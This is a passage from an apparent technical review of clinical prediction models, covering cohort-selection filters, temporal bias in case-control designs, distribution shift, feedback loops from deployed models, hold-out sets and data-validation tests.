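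Johnson and colleagues rebuilt the cohorts from 28 papers that predicted patient deaths. Their boosted trees equalled or beat the best published model in 82% of cases, and a logistic regression did so in 64%. The rebuilt cohorts may have been easier to predict, and many of the original studies had predicted deaths only as a check on other work, which weakens this evidence against the published models. Johnson and colleagues think sharing code is the simplest way to make a cohort reproducible, but code was available for only three of the 28 papers.

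### Filters that remove patients

Some exclusions never appear in a list of inclusion rules because researchers think of them as data cleaning. In *Beyond the Model*, Subedar, Campbell and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of eleven such filters on intensive-care data from MIMIC-III. They arranged seven vital signs by hour over each patient's first 24 hours, giving 168 cells per patient. They applied the filters one at a time and trained random forests on each version of the data to predict in-hospital death and intensive-care stays of more than three days.

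| Filter | Rule | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible values (seven filters, one per vital sign) | For example, heart rate outside 1 to 600 beats a minute, or temperature outside 21 to 50 °C | Single readings |
| Filling gaps | Estimate a missing cell from the three nearest readings in time | Nothing |
| Long missing segment | Any vital sign missing for 10 or more hours in a row | The whole patient |
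| Long gap | All vital signs missing for two or more hours in a row | The whole patient |
| High invalid data | At least 10% of the 168 cells missing or zero | The whole patient |

Removing impossible values is easy to justify. The highest recorded heart rate was 9,999,999 beats a minute. The heart-rate filter deleted 507 of 1,158,296 readings (0.04%), which lowered the maximum to 459, the mean from 98.6 to 90 and the standard deviation from 9,291.5 to 24.4. The median stayed at 86. The filter's limits are deliberately wide because heart rate can reach about 500 beats a minute in ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm, and a model of deaths should include such readings.

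Removing impossible values from all seven vital signs slightly reduced accuracy in predicting long stays. Subedar and colleagues suggest that errors can be more common in one outcome group than the other, which would help a model tell the groups apart. They still recommend removing these values, because a clinical model should not rely on broken sensors.

The filters that remove whole patients are harder to defend. If nurses take a patient's temperature every four hours and record everything else hourly, the temperature row has 18 empty cells, or 10.7% of all 168, and the high-invalid-data rule removes the patient even though their care was normal. The long-gap rule can remove a patient who spends two hours away from the monitors for a scan. Subedar and colleagues argue that patients with interrupted monitoring are often those who are sicker, having procedures or moving between units, and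 a live model would still have to score them.

The study is unclear on whether these filters make deaths easier or harder to predict. One passage describes a very negative effect for all three, but another describes a notable improvement for the high-invalid-data filter, which it attributes to the two outcome groups moving further apart. It is safer to conclude that the filters changed the data and the predictions, and that the same filter could help with one task and hurt with the other.

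Subedar and colleagues suggest two checks for a filter. The first compares how much the filter shifts the average vital signs of patients who died and of those who survived. The second, McNemar's test, uses the patients on whom only one of two models is right to judge whether the difference between the models could be due to chance. They treat a p-value below 0.0001 as a sign that the filter has changed the problem. That threshold is doubtful, because with about 46,000 stays even a small difference could produce a p-value that low.

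### Choosing patients by what happened later

An exclusion can also depend on the outcome itself, which gives it an effect out of proportion to its size. Chen and colleagues worried that a disease recorded within days of discharge might already have been present during the stay. They therefore removed every stay whose target disease first appeared in the record within seven days, and retrained all their models. For each of the eight diseases, this removed under 1% of the cohort, but it removed a large share of the cases:

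| Follow-up window | Cases removed, MIMIC-III | Cases removed, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 28% | 25% |
| 90 days | 15% | 13% |
| 365 days | 10% | 7% |

For sepsis in MIMIC-III, the exclusion removed 293 of the 35,423 stays, or 0.8%. All 293 were cases, and they made up 31% of the 960 cases within 30 days. The early cases were not unusually concentrated, because 23% would fall in the first seven days if diagnoses were spread evenly over the 30.

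The area under the precision-recall curve fell for every model, partly because the measure tends to drop when cases become rarer. The ranking of the models also changed. Chen and colleagues' new method had led its competitors by about three percentage points on average across all windows. This lead disappeared at 30 days but survived for the longer windows. The exclusion fairly tests whether a model can predict diseases that are not yet present, but it doesn't estimate live performance, because nobody at discharge knows which patients will receive a diagnosis within a week.

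Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, advise researchers never to include or exclude patients based on data from after the prediction time. Excluding patients who die breaks this rule, and so does selecting patients for a heart disease model by diagnosis codes that staff assign after discharge. The heart disease model would learn from patients whom a live system could not yet identify. Researchers can instead select patients by the reason for admission or by diagnoses from earlier stays, or start predictions when a patient moves to the cardiology ward.

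Albu and colleagues also describe accidental exclusions that occur before researchers receive the data. If a hospital once recorded "central catheter" under a misspelt name, or if its kidney ward records dialysis catheters on a special form, a query for catheter patients misses some of them without an error message. Researchers can rarely detect this from the extracted data, because they cannot see how each ward records its work.

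#### Working backwards from the outcome

Researchers often build a dataset by finding people who had the outcome and matching them to people who did not. *Design matters in patient-level prediction* compares this case-control design with a cohort design. In a case-control design, researchers take features from before the date of the outcome. In a cohort design, they take features from before the date when a patient meets the entry rule, then look for the outcome after that date.

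Engineers might train a sepsis model on records from exactly six hours before onset and on records of other patients at matched times. If the model separates the two groups well, they may say that it predicts sepsis six hours ahead. In live use, however, it also scores patients who are 20 hours from onset, and its training data included no such patients labelled "sepsis". The engineers could choose the six-hour point only because they already knew when sepsis began. Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, call this fault temporal bias.

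They demonstrated it with childbirth, whose timing is well understood. From US insurance claims for 2015, they took 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December and matched them by age and postal area to 30,000 who did not give birth that year. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks to predict delivery from one month of claims, in three versions:

| Training data | Test data | Result |
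|---|---|---|
| The month three months before delivery, or before a matched date | The same kind of month | Best performance |
| The month three months before delivery, or before a matched date | January | Performance collapsed |
| January | January | In between |

A woman's claims are full of prenatal care three months before delivery, but a woman who will give birth in November is not yet pregnant in January. Models trained on claims from late pregnancy predicted with high confidence that such women would not give birth, and these missed cases caused most of the drop in performance. The neural network beat the logistic regression on the artificial test but did worse on the January test, so the flawed design also made the worse model look better. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that childbirth is an extreme example, because the records change sharply at the start of pregnancy. The bias would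 be smaller for an illness that develops slowly, and absent for features that never change, such as genes.

Taking equal numbers of cases and controls also inflates precision, because cases are far rarer in live use.

The choice of period can also create a finding that other researchers fail to reproduce. A Spanish study that asked about diet over the previous year found fewer heart attacks among people who ate the most olive oil, but an Italian study that asked about the previous two years did not. Yuan and colleagues simulated both designs with records from a long-running study of American nurses. The one-year simulations reproduced the protective effect, but only 41% of the two-year simulations found a statistically significant one.

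Yuan and colleagues still support case-control studies, which are cheap and make good use of rare cases. They suggest choosing the look-back time at random for each case, as long as the times reach far enough back, or taking several periods from each patient's history. A cohort study with a fixed starting date, such as 1 January or a birthday, avoids the problem because a hospital can apply the same rule to its current patients.

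### Three faults in one benchmark

Leakage, a poor label and a badly assembled cohort can all affect the same result, and fixing one can expose another. *OncoTraj* (Sarkar and Thakur, 2026) documents such a case in a public benchmark of 813 people with a form of lung cancer who took osimertinib as their first targeted treatment. The models had to predict whether the cancer would progress, using data available at the start of treatment.

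| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Label "ever progresses", with leakage | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| Label "ever progresses", leakage removed | About 0.5 |
| Label "progresses within 12 months", with the source of each record as a feature | 0.716 |
| The same label, without the source | 0.680 |
| The same label, largest source only | 0.596 |

Sarkar and Thakur's first scores were suspiciously high. Two features, the share of tumour DNA with a mutation and the change in that share, included samples taken after treatment began, some of them close to the time of progression. When Sarkar and Thakur limited every feature to earlier records, the AUROC fell to chance.

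The label caused the second result. Nearly every patient on this drug eventually gets worse, so "ever progresses" hardly distinguishes one patient from another. Sarkar and Thakur replaced it with progression within 12 months, which occurred in 45% of the patients they could label. They dropped 53 patients whose follow-up ended before 12 months without progression. Whatever happened to those patients, the share for the whole group must lie between about 42% and 49%, so excluding them changed it little.

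The new label introduced a fault in the cohort. The patients came from three sources, one of which, a clinical trial with 107 patients, had published no individual dates of progression. Sarkar and Thakur gave all 107 the trial's typical time to progression, about 19 months, so they all counted as "no progression within 12 months". A model could therefore predict the label for these patients from their source alone. Removing the source from the features lowered the AUROC from 0.716 to 0.680, and Sarkar and Thakur present the lower figure as their main result.

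Some of that 0.680 still comes from recognising the source, because other features can reveal it. The most influential feature was a mutation in the TP53 gene. Among labelled patients, 64% of those from the largest source had the mutation, compared with 15% of those from the other two sources, who were mostly trial patients. A model that learns to predict no early progression when the mutation is absent is therefore partly learning to identify trial patients. In the whole dataset, 59% of patients with the mutation and 29% of those without it progressed within 12 months. In the largest source alone, the figures were 60% and 42%.

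Sarkar and Thakur's strictest test used only the 91 test patients from that source. The AUROC was 0.596 (95% confidence interval 0.478 to 0.714), so the model may be no better than guessing. The mutation probably carries some information, because the association had the same direction in the two sources with real dates, but the test is too small to show that a model can use it. Sarkar and Thakur plan to remove the trial patients from this task in the next version unless individual dates become available.

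## Populations that change after a model is deployed

A model may do badly after deployment even if its team removed every leak, chose a sensible label and included the right patients in the cohort, because it was trained on past patients and has to score new ones. Any difference between the two groups is a distribution shift. A shift can come from outside, as with an epidemic or a new billing rule, or from the model itself, when staff act on its predictions and so change the records it is later trained on.

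### Changes in inputs, frequency and risk

Let x be a patient's features, and let y be 1 if the patient falls ill and 0 if not. The chance of each combination splits up in two ways, where the bar means "given":

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, p(x), while p(y | x), the risk for a patient with given features, stays the same. Suppose sepsis develops in 20% of a hospital's patients over 70 and in 5% of younger ones, and a third of patients are over 70. Overall, 10% develop sepsis. The hospital then opens a large clinic for young adults, and the share over 70 falls to a tenth. The overall rate falls to 6.5%, but the risk in each age group is the same, so a model that learned those risks correctly is still correct.

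Label shift is a change in how common the outcome is, p(y), while p(x | y) stays the same. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of flu. In flu season, more people with a cough have flu, but the share of flu patients who cough need not change.

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), the relation between the features and the outcome. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, found an example from 2019, when Medicare stopped paying for inpatient consultations. The share of all cases that had a consultation in the next three months fell from 0.52% to 0.35%. Among patients with heart failure, many of whom have Medicare, it fell from 7.5% to 1.8%, so heart failure went from a strong predictor of a consultation to a weak one.

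Label shift and concept shift overlap, because label shift also changes p(y | x). For example, a patient with a cough is less likely to have flu in summer than in winter. But engineers can write down a rule for how label shift changes every patient's risk, which they can't do for most concept shifts.

### A fixed threshold and a changing outcome

Suppose that a sepsis model's alert threshold gives it a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. Neither figure changes under label shift, but precision does, as the comparison of sepsis definitions showed. The table follows 1,000 patients before and after sepsis becomes rarer:

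| | 10% develop sepsis | 2% develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (80% of them) | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts (10% of the others) | 90 | 98 |
| Precision | 80 / 170 = 47% | 16 / 114 = 14% |

Sepsis became one-fifth as common, but the number of alerts fell by only a third. The AUROC is the same in both columns, so a team that watched only the AUROC would see no problem.

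The predicted risks are now too high, and engineers can correct them without retraining. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of sepsis are the odds for the whole population multiplied by p(x | y = 1) / p(x | y = 0), which label shift leaves alone. If π is the share of patients with the outcome, then:

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

When π falls from 10% to 2%, the odds multiplier is 0.0204 / 0.1111, or 0.184. A score of 0.30 has odds of 0.43, which the multiplier reduces to 0.079, a risk of 7%. To alert only for patients whose risk is above 30%, the hospital now has to set the threshold at an old score of 0.70. In a logistic model, the correction subtracts 1.69 from the constant. It does not change the order of the patients, so it cannot make the model better at distinguishing higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

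The correction fails if p(x | y) has changed. At the new clinic, the share with sepsis fell from 10% to 6.5% because the patients were younger. Applying the formula would lower the predicted risk for a patient over 70 from 20% to 13.5%, although the true risk is still 20%. The correction would also fail if the hospital adopted a stricter definition of sepsis, since the patients who met it would probably be sicker than those who met the old one. An engineer who sees only that the outcome has become rarer can't tell which of these has happened.

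The remedy for covariate shift is instead to retrain with each old case weighted by p_new(x) / p_old(x). In the clinic example, patients over 70 get a weight of 0.1 / 0.333 = 0.3 and younger patients get 0.9 / 0.667 = 1.35. Weighting matters most when the model is too simple to fit every kind of patient well, and it cannot help with kinds of patients who were never in the training data.

Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, applied weights of this sort to records of liver surgery at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan. They studied calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The more two hospitals' patients differed, the worse a model from one was calibrated at the other, with a rank correlation of 0.61 among patients who had surgery alone and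 0.74 among those who also had chemotherapy. Weighting the training data towards published averages for such patients improved calibration in most settings. Given the correlation, they also warn that a model may pass a test at one outside hospital because that hospital's patients resemble the original ones.

### How much models decay

Ji and colleagues measured decay using insurance claims from more than 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They chose 242 outcomes, such as a first diagnosis of type 2 diabetes or an abnormal blood test within three months. For each outcome and year, they trained one logistic regression on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, then tested both on current patients. They counted a shift if the newer model's AUROC was more than 0.01 higher and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

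Of 1,010 combinations of outcome and year, 98 (9.7%) showed a shift, and 62 of those were in 2020, during the pandemic. Of the 36 earlier cases, 32 were laboratory outcomes, and some of those reflected a change in recording rather than in patients. Between 2017 and 2018, for example, laboratories changed the formula they used for kidney function, and the claims data stored each formula's results separately. A model trained on the old formula's results therefore appeared wrong about patients whose poor kidney function was recorded under the new one. When Ji and colleagues merged the six kidney outcomes into one, the 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUROC of about 0.91 on the 2018 patients.

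Ji and colleagues also searched for groups of patients on whom the older model did worse, and found one in 93.0% of the combinations. This figure is less alarming than it looks, because the search was designed to find such groups and could use the outcome to define them, as in "patients aged 45 to 50 who turn out to have cancer". A hospital cannot identify that group when it makes its predictions. The 9.7% may understate the problem, because a model in real use may be several years old and this test measured only one year of ageing.

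In 2008 the Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC data replaced its intensive-care record system, CareVue, with MetaVision. Nestor and colleagues found an extreme fall in AUROC that year. Adam and colleagues later found no such fall after matching the codes the two systems use for the same measurement, so the fall probably came from a change in the pipeline rather than in the patients.

Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, went further. Pike trained models on 12,518 patients from the CareVue years and tested them on 7,762 from the MetaVision years, then trained new models on the MetaVision patients and tested those on two other groups. One was 21,682 later patients at the same hospital, and the other was 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals. All the models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care.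 Pike compared three sets of features, each of which included the one before it:

| Features of the MetaVision models | AUROC, same hospital in later years | AUROC, 204 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Trends and variability added | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Timing and frequency of measurements added | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends in blood pressure or lactate improved predictions at every hospital. The timing of measurements improved them at the original hospital, where staff kept similar habits, but not at the others. When Pike trained on the many-hospital data instead, the timing features did improve predictions at hospitals left out of training and in Boston.

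Pike then deleted measurements at random to imitate a ward that monitors patients less. With a quarter of the measurements left, the model with timing features did worse than the model without them. Retraining on similarly thinned records made the model with timing features the better one again, but the retrained model did worse on complete records. The deletions were artificial, since nurses do not skip measurements at random, but they let Pike separate a change in measurement from a change in patients, which is rarely possible with real data.

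Some models perform well at sites they were not trained on. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, trained one logistic regression on half of a group of 46 American hospitals and tested it on the rest. They found no consistent decline in performance, though they had expected a considerable one. At the largest test hospital, the shared model had an AUROC of 0.849, while a model trained on 2,400 of the hospital's own patients reached 0.796. Across all the test hospitals the AUROC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933, though some of that spread must be chance, since the smallest hospitals had only about 500 stays. Calibration also varied, with deaths ranging from 44% below the model's prediction to 43% above it, so a hospital that adopted the model would have needed to adjust the predicted risks even if the model ranked patients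 well.

### Alarms on inputs and late labels

The easiest kind of alarm for deciding when to retrain a model compares each feature's distribution this month with its distribution in the training data. It needs no labels, so it can run on the day the data arrive, but it measures only p(x), and a model can go wrong while p(x) stays the same. When Medicare stopped paying for consultations, heart failure was no less common than before, so an alarm on the inputs could have missed the change completely.

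Such alarms also go off when nothing is wrong. Suppose a hospital group compares the ages of 100,000 patients in one quarter with those of 100,000 in the next, and the standard deviation of age is 15 years. The standard error of the difference in average age is 15 × √(2 / 100,000), or 0.067 years. A ten-week rise in the average age is nearly three standard errors, which would trigger most alarms but hardly affect anyone's predicted risk. If 200 features are tested every month at a 5% significance level, about ten alarms would go off each time by chance alone. Real shifts can be harmless too. Ji and colleagues found 781 features whose frequency changed between 2019 and 2020. The models for all the outcomes used much the same features, but the previous year's model had clearly fallen behind for only 62 outcomes.

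Watching for a drop in a model's AUROC is better, but it can also mislead. Ji and colleagues tried this simpler test, which compares a model's score this year with its score last year. It falsely flagged a shift for high prothrombin time, a sign of slow blood clotting, in both 2018 and 2020. The older model's score had dropped, but a new model trained on current data did no better, so retraining would not have helped. The test raised 35 such false alarms and missed 61 of the 98 real shifts. For example, it missed the shift for colonoscopy in 2020, when the examination became rarer. The 2019 model's AUROC rose that year, but a model trained on 2020 data did much better.

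A model's performance can't be tested until outcomes are known. Suppose a model predicts death within 30 days at a hospital with 20 such deaths a month, and its recall falls from 80% to 70%. The hospital needs about 137 deaths, or seven months of data, to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level. It must then wait another month for the last outcomes, so it would learn of the problem after about eight months. Staff sometimes notice a problem sooner. The University of Michigan's hospital had to switch off its sepsis alert in April 2020, when the pandemic changed its patients and the alert began to fire without good reason.

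### Feedback loops, direct and hidden

A population can also change because of the model itself, which creates a feedback loop. Sculley and colleagues call a loop direct if a model influences the selection of its own future training data, and hidden if it links two systems through the outside world. In their example of a hidden loop, one system chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews, so a change to either system affects how users click on the other's selections. In a hospital, a model that predicts kidney failure and prompts early treatment changes which patients die, and so changes the records that a separate team uses to train a model that predicts deaths.

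Hidden feedback loops are difficult to find because no single team sees the whole loop. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013) proposes adding small random amounts to a live model's predictions. Nothing else is related to those amounts, so if later predictions rise and fall with them, the model's earlier predictions must be influencing its later ones. In a pilot with about 100,000 records and artificial feedback over five periods, the method detected the feedback accurately. It requires a team to make its live predictions slightly worse.

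Some feedback loops make a model's predictions come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example. A hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so they do not get ECMO, and they die. After retraining on those deaths, the model gives the next such patients a 0% chance. The model appears more accurate, even if ECMO has improved and would now save some of these patients.

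### A good alert that looks bad

Preventive care can make a model look less accurate than it is. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would fall ill under ordinary care. A model flags 200 patients, including 80 of the 100. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents half of the 80 illnesses, so only 40 of the 200 flagged patients fall ill.

| | Under ordinary care | In the hospital's records |
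|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who fall ill | 80 | 40 |
| Unflagged patients who fall ill | 20 | 20 |
| Precision | 80 / 200 = 40% | 40 / 200 = 20% |
| Recall | 80 / 100 = 80% | 40 / 60 = 67% |

The 40 patients whom the alert saved count as false alarms. A better treatment would make the model look even worse, and one that prevented all 80 illnesses would reduce its precision and recall to zero.

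Correcting for the changed base rate makes predictions worse for unflagged patients here. Recorded illness fell from 10% to 6%, so the formula would cut their predicted risk from 2.5% to about 1.5%. Their actual risk has not changed, and 20 of the 800 still fall ill.

Evaluating the model only on untreated patients also fails. In this example, only unflagged patients would remain, and the model's recall among them is zero by definition. In real hospitals, doctors treat some unflagged patients and not all flagged ones, but the untreated patients still mostly have low scores. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, warn that ignoring this can raise the rate of false alarms about a model's decline. They also used simulations to study how too much trust in a model can delay the discovery of a real decline. If doctors treat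 every flagged patient, there are no data on how flagged patients fare without treatment.

An alert can also stop the hospital from recording the outcome. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates a model that advises doctors not to order a laboratory test when its result is predictable. If they follow the advice, the records contain only the results that the model was unsure of, so its AUROC is measured only on the hardest cases. The paper proposes hiding some alerts at random. If the hospital hides one alert in ten, the evaluation can count each result from those patients ten times to make up for the nine missing ones.

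### What retraining does

Suppose the hospital retrains its model on the records in the table and sends an alert when the predicted risk is above 30%. The flagged group had a risk of 40% without treatment, but its recorded risk is 20% because doctors treated it, so the new model no longer flags it. Doctors stop the treatment, and 40 more patients in every 1,000 fall ill. The next records show a risk of 40% again, so the third model restores the alert. If this cycle continues, every second model causes harm, even though each is accurate on its training data.

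Simulations with real records show how large such effects could be. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid and colleagues used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston, and varied how often doctors followed a model's advice and how well the treatment worked. They set each threshold to keep recall at 90%.

| Situation | Loss |
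|---|---|
| Retraining a model of deaths once, after use | 9% to 39% of specificity |
| Building a model of deaths after a kidney-injury model is in use | 8% to 15% of specificity |
| Using both models at once | 1% to 28% of each one's effective accuracy |

The last two rows describe hidden feedback loops. No method of updating worked in every setting. The ranges are wide because nobody knows in advance how closely doctors will follow a model or how much their treatment will help. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking the patients affected by predictions.

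Adam and colleagues simulated a self-fulfilling loop using 31,269 intensive-care stays from MIMIC, about 10% of which ended in death. They assumed that when the model wrongly predicted a death, the patient would receive only comfort care and then die, so each false positive became a positive label in the next round of training. They chose a threshold that flagged 20% of the survivors and updated the model repeatedly, resetting the threshold each time to keep that rate in the available data.

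With logistic regression, the false-positive rate on untouched test patients kept rising while the AUROC stayed level. All the patients' scores had risen together, so their order stayed much the same, but more and more survivors were above the threshold. Refitting on only the latest year's data, which Nestor and colleagues had recommended after the change of record system, was one of the worst ways to update, because the latest year contains the most altered labels and older data dilute them. Good advice for handling outside changes can therefore make a feedback loop worse.

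The rise was slower when the simulated doctors followed the model only part of the time. The best remedy Adam and colleagues tried was to discard every new case the model had flagged. They describe their simulation as a worst case, and it is extreme, because it assumes that patients who would have survived always die if given comfort care.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo and colleagues gave a formal account of such loops in 2020 under the name performative prediction. Let θ stand for a model's weights and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use the model. Retraining chooses

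θ_next = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θ_now)

A model is stable if retraining on the data that result from deploying it gives the same model back. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, restates an earlier theorem that repeated retraining converges to a stable model under three conditions. The error function must curve upward everywhere by at least some γ > 0, its slope must change at a rate of at most L, and ε, which measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, must be less than γ / L. If any condition fails, convergence is not guaranteed.

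*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) considers a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated. If doctors treat a share of such patients equal to the model's score, r, the recorded risk is 0.1r + 0.5(1 − r), or 0.5 − 0.4r. A first model trained on untreated patients gives a score of 50%. Repeated retraining then gives 30%, 38%, 34.8% and 36.1%, and the scores settle at 0.5 / 1.4, or 35.7%.

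At that point the model's predictions are right, but only 36% of the patients get treatment, although all of them have an untreated risk of 50%. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues object to stability as a goal for this reason. Doctors want to know the risk before treatment, but a stable model predicts the risk after the treatment its own predictions have prompted.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies this kind of recursion in general. The average outcome is s + βf, where f is the current prediction, s is the part that does not depend on the model, and β is the strength of the feedback. In the example above, s is 50% and β is −0.4, and two rounds of retraining are enough to recover both. The score moved by −20 points and then by +8, so β = 8 / −20 = −0.4. The untreated risk, s, is then 30% + 0.4 × 50% = 50%. But Hardt also shows that this method fails if s or β changes between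 rounds, and such outside changes are the usual reason for retraining.

Hardt's new result concerns strong feedback. Suppose a video site predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes videos with high predictions. If a video's underlying appeal is s minutes and a prediction of f adds βf minutes of watch time, each retraining replaces f with s + βf. With s = 10 and β = 1.2, the predictions go from 10 to 22 to about 36 minutes and keep growing. Adding a penalty δ on large predictions changes the rule to (s + βf) / (1 + δ), which converges whenever |β| < 1 + δ. With δ = 1, the prediction settles at 10 / 0.8, or 12.5 minutes. If β is the same for every video, the final predictions are proportional to s, so the site still ranks the videos by their underlying appeal.

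The ranking can be wrong if β varies between videos. With no penalty, a video with s = 10 and β = 0.5 settles at 20 minutes, while a worse one with s = 8 and β = 0.7 settles at 26.7. A penalty of δ = 1 restores the correct order, at 6.7 and 6.2 minutes. These results describe exact averages in a simplified model. They explain why loops can settle, but a hospital would need to know its own β to use them to choose a safe penalty.

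### Hold-outs and their cost

Sculley and colleagues suggest using some randomisation to limit the effect of a direct feedback loop. Adam and colleagues object that doctors would lose trust in a model that treated two similar patients differently. A hospital can instead use a hold-out set, a random group of patients for whom it calculates no score and whom doctors treat as they would have without the model. Engineers then retrain on those patients alone, because their records show the risk under ordinary care. Since the group is chosen at random, comparing it with everyone else also works as a clinical trial of the model, as *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) points out.

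Patients in the hold-out set lose whatever benefit the model brings. At a hospital with 10,000 patients a year and the alert in the earlier table, holding out 1,000 patients to allow a sound update would mean 100 illnesses among them instead of 60. If the hospital instead retrained on all its records and the alert disappeared for a year, 400 more patients would fall ill. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue on such grounds that not holding patients out can be unethical, because the alternatives harm the whole population. The argument depends on outside change as well as feedback, since a hospital whose patients never changed could keep the original model.

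The hold-out set should be neither too small nor too large. Suppose that each held-out patient loses 1 unit of benefit, and that every other patient loses 100 / n units through the errors of a model trained on n held-out patients. With 10,000 patients, the total loss is 10,000 units if 100 are held out, 1,900 if 1,000 are, and 5,100 if 5,000 are. With a million patients, the best size is about 10,000, so a population a hundred times larger needs a hold-out set only ten times larger. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about gradual drift, the total loss for N patients need grow no faster than N^(2/3), whereas the loss from using a biased model grows in proportion to N. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that doctors can often prevent with aspirin. If the score were refitted on women who had already taken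 aspirin because of it, it would underestimate the danger for later patients.

How to choose the patients is an ethical question as well as a statistical one. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare three ways:

| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals at random, without asking them | Represents the whole population | A doctor lacks information that could help a patient who never agreed to this |
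| Whole hospitals or areas at random | Patients at one hospital get the same care | Care depends on where people live, and the chosen places may be unusual |
| Volunteers | Patients choose for themselves | Volunteers differ from other people, so the new model may be less accurate for those who stay out |

The hospital withholds only the score from held-out patients, who can still have any treatment they and their doctor agree on. In Britain, a hospital does not need a patient's consent to use a prediction model in their care. Chislett and colleagues think withholding a model may require consent, because it benefits other patients rather than the person concerned. They add that a hold-out set may be unjustifiable, even with volunteers, if missing a treatment could cause serious harm. This is a problem for a sepsis alert, because the more the alert helps patients, the more harm withholding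 it does.

The main alternative is to predict what would happen to a patient under each possible treatment, which Balcarcel and colleagues call prediction under intervention. Such a model can use the records of treated patients because it accounts for treatment. It works best with data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, it depends on the assumption that nothing unrecorded influenced both the treatment and the outcome. It also needs records of what the doctors did, and Chislett and colleagues doubt that most British hospitals could supply them, because hospital systems seldom record which treatments a score prompted.

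## Tests, tools and reporting rules introduced since 2015

A hold-out set protects retraining from feedback, but not from a broken join or a leaky column. Since 2015, engineers and researchers have developed remedies for those faults, and many are much easier to apply than withholding a model from patients.

### The ML Test Score

*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), written by a group of Google engineers that included Sculley, turned the earlier warnings into 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. For example, a team should check that each feature is useful enough to justify keeping it, that a simpler model would not do as well, and that it can quickly go back to an earlier model.

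A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point if a system repeats the test automatically. Its final score is the lowest of its totals for the four groups of tests. Suppose the hospital's sepsis team has 4.5 points for data, 3 for model development, 4 for infrastructure and 0.5 for monitoring. Its score is 0.5, which Breck and colleagues take as a warning of possible serious holes in reliability. Adding data tests would not change the score, but one more automatic monitoring test would raise it to 1.5. Breck and colleagues chose the minimum because they think a system needs all four groups, and they admit that it hides much of an individual engineer's work. They describe a score above 3 as strong and one above 5 as exceptional.

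Breck and colleagues also interviewed 36 teams at Google. No single test was used by more than 80% of them. One team found that a thousand-line file that computed its features had no tests. Another realised that it could not detect bad predictions confined to a single country. Several teams had assumed that the larger service supplying their features would catch any problem with the data, but that service may not check everything a small team needs.

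The interviews prompted some teams to add tests. Breck and colleagues report that the scores generally matched people's opinions of the systems, but they did not compare scores with outages, so it is unclear how much reliability an extra point adds.

### Checking data against a schema

A schema describes what each column of data should contain. Breck and colleagues suggest building one by computing statistics from the training data and adjusting them with common knowledge, such as that an adult is between one and ten feet tall. Software then compares each new batch of data with the schema and alerts the team if they differ too much. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019), Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues argue that data deserve as much care as the algorithm, because errors in the input can cancel the benefit of a better model. TensorFlow Data Validation, a tool from Google's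 machine-learning library, can draft a schema automatically from existing data, according to its guide.

A schema for the sepsis model might include these rules:

| Column | Rule |
|---|---|
| Lactate | 3 to 300 milligrams per decilitre, with at most 1% of values outside |
| Result flag | H, L or blank |
| Abnormal results in the past 24 hours | A whole number from 0 to 60, with a hospital average between 4 and 6 |

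If the laboratory switches to millimoles per litre, a worrying lactate of 36 becomes 4, which is still within the schema's range. But a healthy patient's 9 becomes 1, which is outside it, and there are enough healthy patients to trigger an alert on the first batch. The schema also catches the new HH flag the first time it appears. A schema that covered only the finished count would probably miss the flag, because the average count would barely change. This is a reason to check data as close to their source as possible.

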